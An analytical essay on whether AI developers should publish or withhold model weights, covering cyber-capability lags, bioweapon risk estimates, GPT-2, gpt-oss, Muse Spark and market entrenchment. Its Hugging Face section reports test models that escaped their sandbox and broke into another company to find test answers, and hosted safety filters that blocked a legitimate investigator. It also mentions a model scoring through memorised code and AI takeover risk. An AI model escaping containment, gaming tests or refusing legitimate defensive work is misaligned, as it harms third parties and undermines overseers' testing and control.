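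Memorisation, by contrast, can inflate scores. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembered code helps less against a private program the model has never seen. The Japanese tests used publicly documented flaws, so memory may have helped there as well.

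Irregular's attack simulations are harder to pass from memory because they require a chain of dependent steps. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

GLM-5.3 is a closer substitute for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on some tasks than on others. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own scores for Reuters in August. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. CyberGym scores also need careful interpretation. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that in the paper that introduced the test, 759 program crashes yielded only nine new vulnerabilities that people could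 confirm.

The table gathers the lags that the two governments' institutes have estimated.

| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
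| GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking (CAISI, reported by AsiaOne) | Leading American systems | About 4 months |

These lags are short, which supports the view that most of the hacking capability a frontier developer adds by publishing a model would reach the public within a year anyway. They don't cover biology, persuasion or any other use.

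### Why the risk may last longer than the lag

The fading argument can be circular. Substitutes exist partly because other developers release weights, and those developers may be relying on the same argument. Suppose that 1.5 of the worked example's λ of 2.18 comes from other companies' releases and 0.68 from all other routes, such as theft. This split is invented for illustration. If all the other companies withheld their weights, λ would fall to 0.68, and a single release would still add 51% of its original contribution after a year instead of 11%.

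Whether the circularity matters depends on who is deciding. An American company probably has little influence over what Z.ai and Moonshot publish, so it can reasonably take their releases as given. A government writing one rule for many companies can't, because the rule changes λ. The same is true of several leading companies that could agree to withhold their weights together.

A June 2026 column in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to tighten security in government and private systems to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That is good advice whether or not companies release weights. But even a delay of a few months helps if defenders use it, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

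Substitutes reduce the risk that a given release adds without making anyone safer. If one company publishes a dangerous model in January and another publishes an equally dangerous one in June, the formula assigns almost no added risk to the January release from June onwards, even though attackers are no less capable than before. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, because the formula measures one developer's contribution rather than the total danger.

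Some newer models are also poor substitutes for a released one. A hosted model may be more capable than any open-weight model, but its provider can watch how people use it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is concerned that criminals could privately run teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. For them, a stronger model behind a monitored service may be less useful than a weaker one on their own machines. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be a similar case, since it stayed popular for explicit imagery after newer image models came out.

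The arrival of a substitute does not undo earlier harm, so the calculation has to include all the harm expected before then. A low percentage at twelve months does not measure that harm.

### Released weights can gain ability

The formula treats q as fixed, but people can improve a model after its release. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai adds that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up this training, and that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploit-building tests. The Japanese scores of 3.37 and 8.34 are consistent with that.

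GLM-5.2 had been public since June. Anyone who tested it then and judged the risk acceptable was measuring what the model could do with its training so far. Two months later, Z.ai had shown how much more a model built on the same foundation could do. An outsider starting from the public weights might not get the same result, since Z.ai had its own data, methods and computing power. A well-funded rival or government might come closer, and wouldn't have to repeat the expensive first stage of training.

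Suppose new post-training methods make an old model twice as useful to attackers six months after its release. With λ at 2.18, the release then adds 67% of its original contribution instead of 34%. The figure is lower if the same methods also improve the substitutes, and it may be higher for attackers who already have the old weights and have built their tools around them. For a release decision, the relevant q is the most someone could plausibly get out of the weights over the next few years, which is hard to test in advance.

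GLM-5.3's size offers little protection. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion weights. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3 has, and few enough that three large processors could hold a compressed copy.

### What the absence of known attacks can show

If GLM-5.3 builds exploits nearly as well as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general access, one might expect visible damage from its release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic's warning on 6 October 2026 in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and argued that this weakens the case for banning open models.

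It is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the release had let thousands of amateurs shut down hospitals or banks within weeks, people would have noticed, even if they could not prove which model the attackers used. Capability tests also leave out many of the obstacles that real attackers face. ExploitBench runs Chrome's JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox that normally confines it, so an exploit that succeeds in the test would not be enough to break into a user's computer.

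The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence about less visible harm. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with a provider, and exploit code doesn't normally show which model wrote it. Victims often discover intrusions late and may not publish what they find. The institute in Japan refers to reports that attackers have put open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines, so criminals are at least experimenting with them.

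The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none have happened if investigators would probably have found a link to the model. As a rough example, someone might start with a 50% estimate that the release has led to serious attacks. In this example, if it has, there is a 20% chance that investigators would have publicly linked one to the model by early October. If it hasn't, there is a 2% chance of a mistaken report. With no reports, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 45%. If investigators would have found a link 90% of the time, it should fall to about 9%. Nobody has measured how often they would find one, but for private use of a downloaded model the rate is probably closer to 20% than to 90%.

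Lambert soon reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after researchers disclosed a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in late October. Some people called the wave "Black October", and Lambert described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. The disclosures do not settle the argument about open weights, because a disclosure helps users fix a flaw and is not itself an attack. Defenders with hosted models can also find flaws as well as anyone with GLM-5.3. Lambert thought that people were now putting more effort into patching the internet, and expected the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

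### Patching software and protecting people

The risk can fade because substitutes appear or because defenders fix the weaknesses the model can be used to exploit. Fixing them is better because it lowers the total danger, not just one developer's share of it.

Software is well suited to this kind of repair because an update removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Defenders can also run the model attackers use on their own code to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The repair is never complete, because many organisations install updates late and programmers keep introducing new flaws. Still, a model should become less useful to attackers as fewer people run the software it was good at attacking.

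A new virus can spread widely before vaccines are developed and distributed. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would help amateurs make biological weapons. Soon afterward, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models of that kind would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where nobody publishes such weights and hosted models have good safeguards.

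Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks that open-weight models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 through pandemics of that size would take about 0.33 points. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, to include wider economic damage, puts the expected harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

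Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing such a model would be that large, but does not think people worried about AI catastrophes should campaign against release. This is because Greenblatt thinks open weights reduce the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30%. Open weights would do this by helping outside researchers study models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. If a takeover could kill most of humanity, even a small reduction in that chance could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. But the reduction is much harder to estimate than the deaths, and one commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit is uncertain and does not campaign for release either. Greenblatt also expects open weights to become harmful overall once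 models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

Greenblatt's estimate is an annual rate with no built-in end. The rate may rise, since scientists keep publishing knowledge that a model could help someone misuse. Greenblatt's main remedy is for companies that make DNA to order to screen orders more strictly and check who their customers are, which might remove most of the risk at this first level of ability. This would work against every copy of every model. Until such defences exist, a developer has little reason to assume that biological risk fades on the schedule measured for hacking.

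### Waiting for the first small disaster

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a different reason for not restricting open weights in advance. His *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments and voters resist preparing for a threat but react forcefully, perhaps too forcefully, after it has caused some harm. He concludes that preventive campaigns are worth the political effort only if the first harm would come too late to act on. Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't put criminal misuse of open-weight models in this category, because hacking would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

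Alexander extends this argument to biology. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by people outside governments has killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would ban open weights in response.

The strongest objection Alexander raises to his own argument is that bioterrorism is very rare while AI improves very fast. AI might go from doubling the damage of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand before any attack happens, so the warning would never come. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough. The second reply seems weaker, because a government frightened by hacking might focus on patching software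 and leave DNA orders unscreened.

A ban after the first small disaster would also leave all earlier models available for people to keep improving. The plan works if those models are still only slightly dangerous when the disaster happens, and if further post-training can't make them much more dangerous. GLM-5.3 gives reason to doubt both conditions, because its ability to build exploits more than doubled in two months without a new base model, a larger gain than its developer expected.

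A developer who relies on early warning should therefore compare how often the relevant attacks occur with how quickly models improve. Criminals break into computers every day, so a rise in successful attacks could show up within weeks, even if nobody could say which model was responsible. Serious attempts at bioterrorism may be years apart, while Z.ai alone published two generations of its model in under three months in the summer of 2026.

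## Checking whether withholding can be undone

Premise 2 of the asymmetry claim is that a developer who withholds weights can publish them later. Any developer who keeps the file can do this, but developers don't always do it. OpenAI and Meta have each published weights they had first withheld, but OpenAI has kept the weights of all its main models private since GPT-3 in 2020.

### GPT-2, published in four steps

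On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI therefore kept the full model private and published a version about a twelfth of the size. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers called this a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

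OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May it changed the plan to a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It also shared the two largest versions privately with research partners.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
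|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Concern about misuse, based on what the model could write |
| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers gave its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million version |

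Some of these findings did not favour release. In August OpenAI wrote that the surveys of readers made it more cautious. It also estimated that a practical detector of machine-written text would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own detector reached only about 95% by November. One partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and found that the model could produce propaganda for each.

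OpenAI said it published the full GPT-2 model because its text was only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public, and because nobody seemed to be seriously misusing GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but little sign of the skill to carry it out. They acknowledge that this monitoring could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

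Waiting is supposed to produce information, and the nine months did, but much of it came from watching what people did with the smaller versions. A developer that publishes and shares nothing can expect to learn less than OpenAI did.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI then released the full GPT-2, saying it did so partly to give the field a test case. This reversed its decision to withhold the model, but the release added less to what people already had, for good or ill, than it would have in February.

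### gpt-oss, delayed by 25 days

Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model on 11 July 2025, saying the company didn't yet know how long the extra safety tests would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test behind the decision. The OpenAI researchers tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss after downloading it, whereas developers had usually checked whether a model refused dangerous requests before publishing it. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

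They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost none of them and did as well as before on general tests. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and to find mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

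They then compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. The hacking version also did worse than o3. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology version scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above an open-weight DeepSeek model with web browsing. The researchers had not fine-tuned the DeepSeek model or any other comparison model for misuse, so these comparisons probably overstate what gpt-oss added.

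At least part of this work was done before the delay. Wallace and colleagues write that SecureBio finished its analysis before Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2. Gizmodo reported that Kimi K2 came out on the same day as Altman's announcement. OpenAI's own biology tests include Kimi K2, so OpenAI must have run that comparison during the 25 days. Kimi K2 did about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on one of the tests, so its release had lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

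A delay this short suits a specific test better than open-ended study. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on how a system affects society usually takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

The release of gpt-oss is weaker evidence for premise 2 than that of GPT-2, because OpenAI built gpt-oss to be published. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 without publishing the weights. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI was still keeping its "most valuable IP under wraps".

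### Models that stayed closed

gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. In between, the company had built GPT-3, GPT-4 and a series of reasoning models, and sold access to them through its servers. GPT-3 is now far weaker than models that anyone can download, so its weights would be of almost no use to an attacker. OpenAI still hasn't published them. Fear of misuse may have been a good reason to withhold GPT-3 in 2020, but it can't explain why the weights are still private.

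Meta was once the best-known American publisher of weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reported that in 2025 Meta delayed its largest model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". Behemoth had still not appeared in April 2026, when Meta launched a new family of models, Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights but said it hoped to open future versions.

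Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave a safety reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights, saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" (quoted in Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). In internal tests without safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed Meta's threshold for high risk.

Meta changed course fairly quickly. On 10 August it released a different open-weight model and promised more, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). On 15 October it published an open version of Muse Spark itself, with 816 billion weights. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave this version extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's safety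 framework.

This is probably the best recent evidence for premise 2, since a large company withheld a leading model for a stated safety reason and published a version of it six months later. But the published version had been trained further, so nobody outside Meta can use it to check what Wang said about the April model.

### Why developers seldom reverse the decision

A company that sells hosted access earns money from being the only seller, and it stops being the only seller when it publishes the weights. Seven other companies' platforms offered Muse Spark Open to customers on the day Meta released it. Meta kept some commercial control through its licence, which lets many, but not all, developers use the model for free. A company with no other large source of income might not be able to afford to release its weights even on those terms.

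An old model earns less, so publishing it should cost the company less. But it also attracts less interest, and someone still has to test it, choose a licence and check the training data for legal problems. Few companies will pay skilled staff to do that for a product they no longer sell. By then, customers and lawmakers may also have grown used to closed models.

Liability also deters release. AI Frontiers reports that California, New York and several other states have tried to establish or widen developers' liability for what other people do with their models. Someone harmed by a published model might sue the developer, but a researcher who never received the weights has no grounds to sue. A cautious lawyer will therefore usually advise against release, even when a model's benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

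A developer can also lose the option to publish a model's weights later if it deletes them, or if the company fails and nobody keeps the files. A developer can stop hosting a model without deleting its weights, and storing them is cheap. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise keeps later publication possible but doesn't commit Anthropic to it.

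Often, though, nobody revisits the decision. Weights stay withheld unless someone proposes a release, pays for the tests and accepts the blame if it goes wrong. OpenAI had told the public when it would reconsider its decision on GPT-2, and Altman had already promised to publish the model that became gpt-oss. Meta had at least said that it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark. A developer who defends withholding as reversible should therefore name a person to review the decision, set a date for the review, and write down what evidence would be enough to publish.

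### Research that waits and research that never happens

If a developer publishes later, researchers can begin the work they had to postpone, such as looking for ways to detect GPT-2's writing. In May 2019 OpenAI published a large collection of texts by all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was withholding, so outsiders could build detectors without the weights. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest.

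The texts didn't help catch forgers who fine-tune the model first. When Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, another detector's accuracy fell from around 84% to 76%. To study this problem in the full model, researchers had to fine-tune it themselves. Only OpenAI and its partners could do that until November, so everyone else had to wait nine months before they could start.

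Other research is only useful at a particular time. If an outside audit would have found a serious fault in a model while millions of people relied on it, publishing the weights five years later won't help those people. A doctoral student who needs the weights in 2026 will have finished or changed subject by 2029. In such cases withholding causes a permanent loss, even if the developer eventually publishes every file it has.

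Withholding weights most threatens the research that hosted access doesn't normally allow. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers, but a hosted service usually returns only the answers. People who test safeguards need to alter a model and see whether its refusals survive, as Qi and colleagues did when they retested supposedly durable defences. Independent auditors can use the weights to look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert security holes into the code a model writes. With only hosted access, auditors may be unable to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers are still using.

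OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for malicious use. Outsiders can download the model and attempt the same fine-tuning, but they can't fully check OpenAI's conclusion that the result was less dangerous than o3. Wallace and colleagues made the comparison with a special version of o3 that had no refusals, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the o3 results.

Weights also let people adapt a model to needs its developer has no reason to serve. Chavez describes an index of AI projects backed by governments outside the United States and China. At the start of 2026, 23 of its 50 language-model projects were known to build on somebody else's open weights, most commonly those of Meta's Llama. These projects include models for Greek and for Indonesian. As of August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers.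 Many of these must be trivial variations, so the totals are better evidence of demand for weights than of the good people do with them.

Nobody knows how much research withholding has prevented, since nobody records the studies that people never began. The loss from withholding any one model may often be small, because someone developing a new interpretability method can usually try it on another open-weight model, just as an attacker can use a substitute. But studying a different model won't show why a specific closed model misled its users, or whether its refusals are easy to remove.

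### Studies of retired models

Hosted access can also end, and then nobody outside the company can repeat earlier studies. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model that writes computer code. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred research papers had used it. After they and others objected, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access.

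If the weights had been public, researchers wouldn't have needed OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic's promise to preserve retired weights doesn't solve this problem by itself, because outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a file in a company's archive. A developer could solve most of the problem by keeping old versions running for researchers, without publishing the weights. That costs money, especially for large models that few people still want to use.

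### The Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders may need a capable model within hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack on the company carried out by an autonomous AI system, which took many thousands of separate actions. The attacker uploaded a dataset that caused one of the company's servers to run hidden code, then stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

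Hugging Face's monitoring software, which also uses AI, flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the security team wanted to use an AI model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

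The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. The company had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had not published either model's weights, but withholding them did not prevent the attack.

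Supporters of open weights quickly cited the case in support of their view. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that they had let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called the episode a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. In its official disclosure, Hugging Face was more restrained, adding that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

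The facts partly support Ng. GLM-5.2 made the investigation much faster after hosted models had failed. The disclosure doesn't credit it with discovering the attack, though, and investigators could probably have worked through the log without it, only more slowly. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, might also have worked, so the benefit of any single release is smaller than the story suggests. But if every developer had withheld its weights, Hugging Face would have had no such model.

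The extra days could have mattered a great deal in a worse attack. An intruder whose passwords still work can use them while the investigators are reading, and publishing a model the following year can't reverse the theft of private data. Defenders can also lose hosted access for reasons unrelated to them, as they did when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

### Access for vetted outsiders

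Developers can meet some of these needs without publishing weights. They can give selected researchers hosted access with fewer restrictions, or send them the weights under a contract.

The GPT-2 partnerships show that this can work. OpenAI gave four institutions access to versions it was still withholding, for studies that the public versions could not fully support. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's writing, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist propaganda, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas studied how to detect text from fine-tuned copies. OpenAI used their early results in its decisions about release.

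OpenAI's partnership programme was also slow and small. Solaiman and colleagues write that the agreements required "extensive negotiation", and not every organisation that discussed one became a partner. People OpenAI had never heard of had to wait for the public release, even if they had good ideas.

Researchers who depend on a developer's permission may also hesitate to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that auditors could lose early access if they share unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets access. This would reduce favouritism, provided the developer had to accept the board's choices.

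After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Both groups planned to publish their findings and the terms on which they worked. Outsiders can therefore investigate even a model that its developer never meant to release. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and closed it to research. This is a reasonable precaution after a model has broken into another company, but anyone who later has a new question about the model will need OpenAI to restore access.

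OpenAI also has a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models for defensive work, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided the blocked requests, but it would still have had to send its attack logs, and any credentials in them, to an outside company. Hugging Face didn't yet know that this company's models had carried out the break-in.

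Giving vetted defenders the weights in advance would solve both problems, though each recipient would increase the risk of a leak. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run on their own machines and to have it ready before an attack. A company that no developer has vetted would need an open-weight model to follow this advice.

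## Judging whether withholding entrenches closed developers

Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights for two years and then publishes them. By then, customers have built software around the hosted version, the developer has spent their fees on a better model, and lawmakers have written rules with hosted models in mind. Publishing the weights reverses none of this. If withholding helped the developer gain a lead that lasts after publication, the developer is entrenched, and withholding, too, has done harm that can't be undone.

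### Who makes the argument

Ben Brooks gave the fullest version of this argument in a guest commentary for AI Frontiers in August 2025. Brooks saw OpenAI and Meta adopting the same practice of publishing models that trail the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. If that continued, Brooks argued, everyone would depend on a few firms for capable AI, and small businesses and public agencies would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies", which Brooks calls digital feudalism. Brooks proposes allowing powerful open models by default, perhaps with outside testing before release, and restricting them only on strong evidence.

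NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the industry's version of this argument. Companies wrote the letter, dated 24 July 2026, after US officials threatened action over Kimi K3. It was first published with 25 signatures, including those of Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face. It warns of customers becoming "locked into a single provider" and calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure". It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. The signatories ask for computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models.

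The list grew to 235 companies within days, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

Many of the letter's signatories profit when weights are free. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs a model, and IBM sells consulting and software to go with its own models. Cloud companies can rent out machines to run models that they didn't pay to train. RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include IBM and Microsoft, describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model". Signing didn't commit anyone to publish anything, and OpenAI signed while keeping its main models private. The letter is good evidence of what these companies want from Washington, but it doesn't measure how concentrated the market is.

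Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds a political concern. If a handful of closed providers dominate, they may capture their regulators, gaining enough influence to shape the rules in their own favour, and those rules may keep newcomers out. Like the letter, it addresses government restrictions, not a single developer's choice to withhold.

None of the three estimates how long a closed company's lead would last or what it would take to end it. They show that concentration could be harmful, but not that it would be impossible to reverse.

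### Fable 5, switched off for 18 days

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two hosted models worldwide also shows that customers can lose access to a hosted model without having any say.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that block most of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had launched it to the public only three days before the letter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

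The ban applied inside the United States and abroad. It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Americans lost access too, because Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

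Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, while others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Either way, a customer could neither foresee the decision nor appeal it.

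The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also added a new filter to block attempts to build exploits.

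Z.ai used the gap left by the shutdown to advertise GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, wrote that the company released the model the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. Z.ai did announce the model that day, but the weights came later. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, Z.ai's founder announced on 13 June that the model was "fully open" and set its launch for 5:21, the minute at which Anthropic had received its letter. At first only subscribers to Z.ai's hosted coding service could use it, and Hugging Face did not yet have the weights, so Z.ai's initial answer to the shutdown of one hosted model was another hosted model. Z.ai later released the weights as promised, and in July Hugging Face was running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

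Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model the following day, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as replies to Washington. The timing and slogans may well have been replies, but the models must already have been well under way, because nobody builds such a model in a day or two.

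The case supports part of the entrenchment argument. Access to a hosted model depends on the developer and the developer's government, and either can end it overnight. In April, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested that American companies tell foreign governments that sovereignty means "continuity under crisis", which US services could provide. Two months later, the US government interrupted one of those services. The interruption would not have affected a user with a downloaded model of the same quality.

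But the order seems to have given Anthropic's customers a reason to leave, whereas entrenched suppliers keep theirs after a shock like this. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, write that the loss of trust will be hard to repair, but they were writing on the day access returned and could not yet have measured the loss. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported experts' view that erratic decisions about access were hurting American efforts to sell AI abroad. An analyst who spoke to Fortune (2026) in August thought companies moved to Chinese models mainly because of cost and partly because of unpredictable US policy.

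### How a closed developer's lead could last

A closed developer's lead could persist because customers find it expensive to leave, profits pay for the next model, the law favours dominant companies, or governments come to depend on a supplier. These causes take very different amounts of time to reverse.

**Switching costs.** A company that moves to another model has to rewrite its instructions, rebuild connections to its own software and test everything again. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for Claude Opus 4.8. According to RedMonk, Kimi K3 costs roughly half as much, so the company would save about $50,000 a month if K3 does the work equally well. If the move costs $300,000, the savings would cover it in six months. A hospital group that has to repeat a formal safety approval might spend $3 million on the move, which would take five years to recover at the same monthly saving.

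Most customers can probably switch models fairly easily, since many programs can send the same request to different models with little change. Switching is harder for customers who have had a model fine-tuned on the provider's servers or have spent years building procedures around one model's behavior. If they keep their own test questions and training data, they can prepare a replacement quickly. A late release of the weights helps them only if they want to run the same model they already use.

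A company with many customers can spend their fees on chips and research, which makes its next model better and attracts more customers. It also collects records of how people use its models and where the models fail. Publishing old weights doesn't give competitors the money, the chips or those records.

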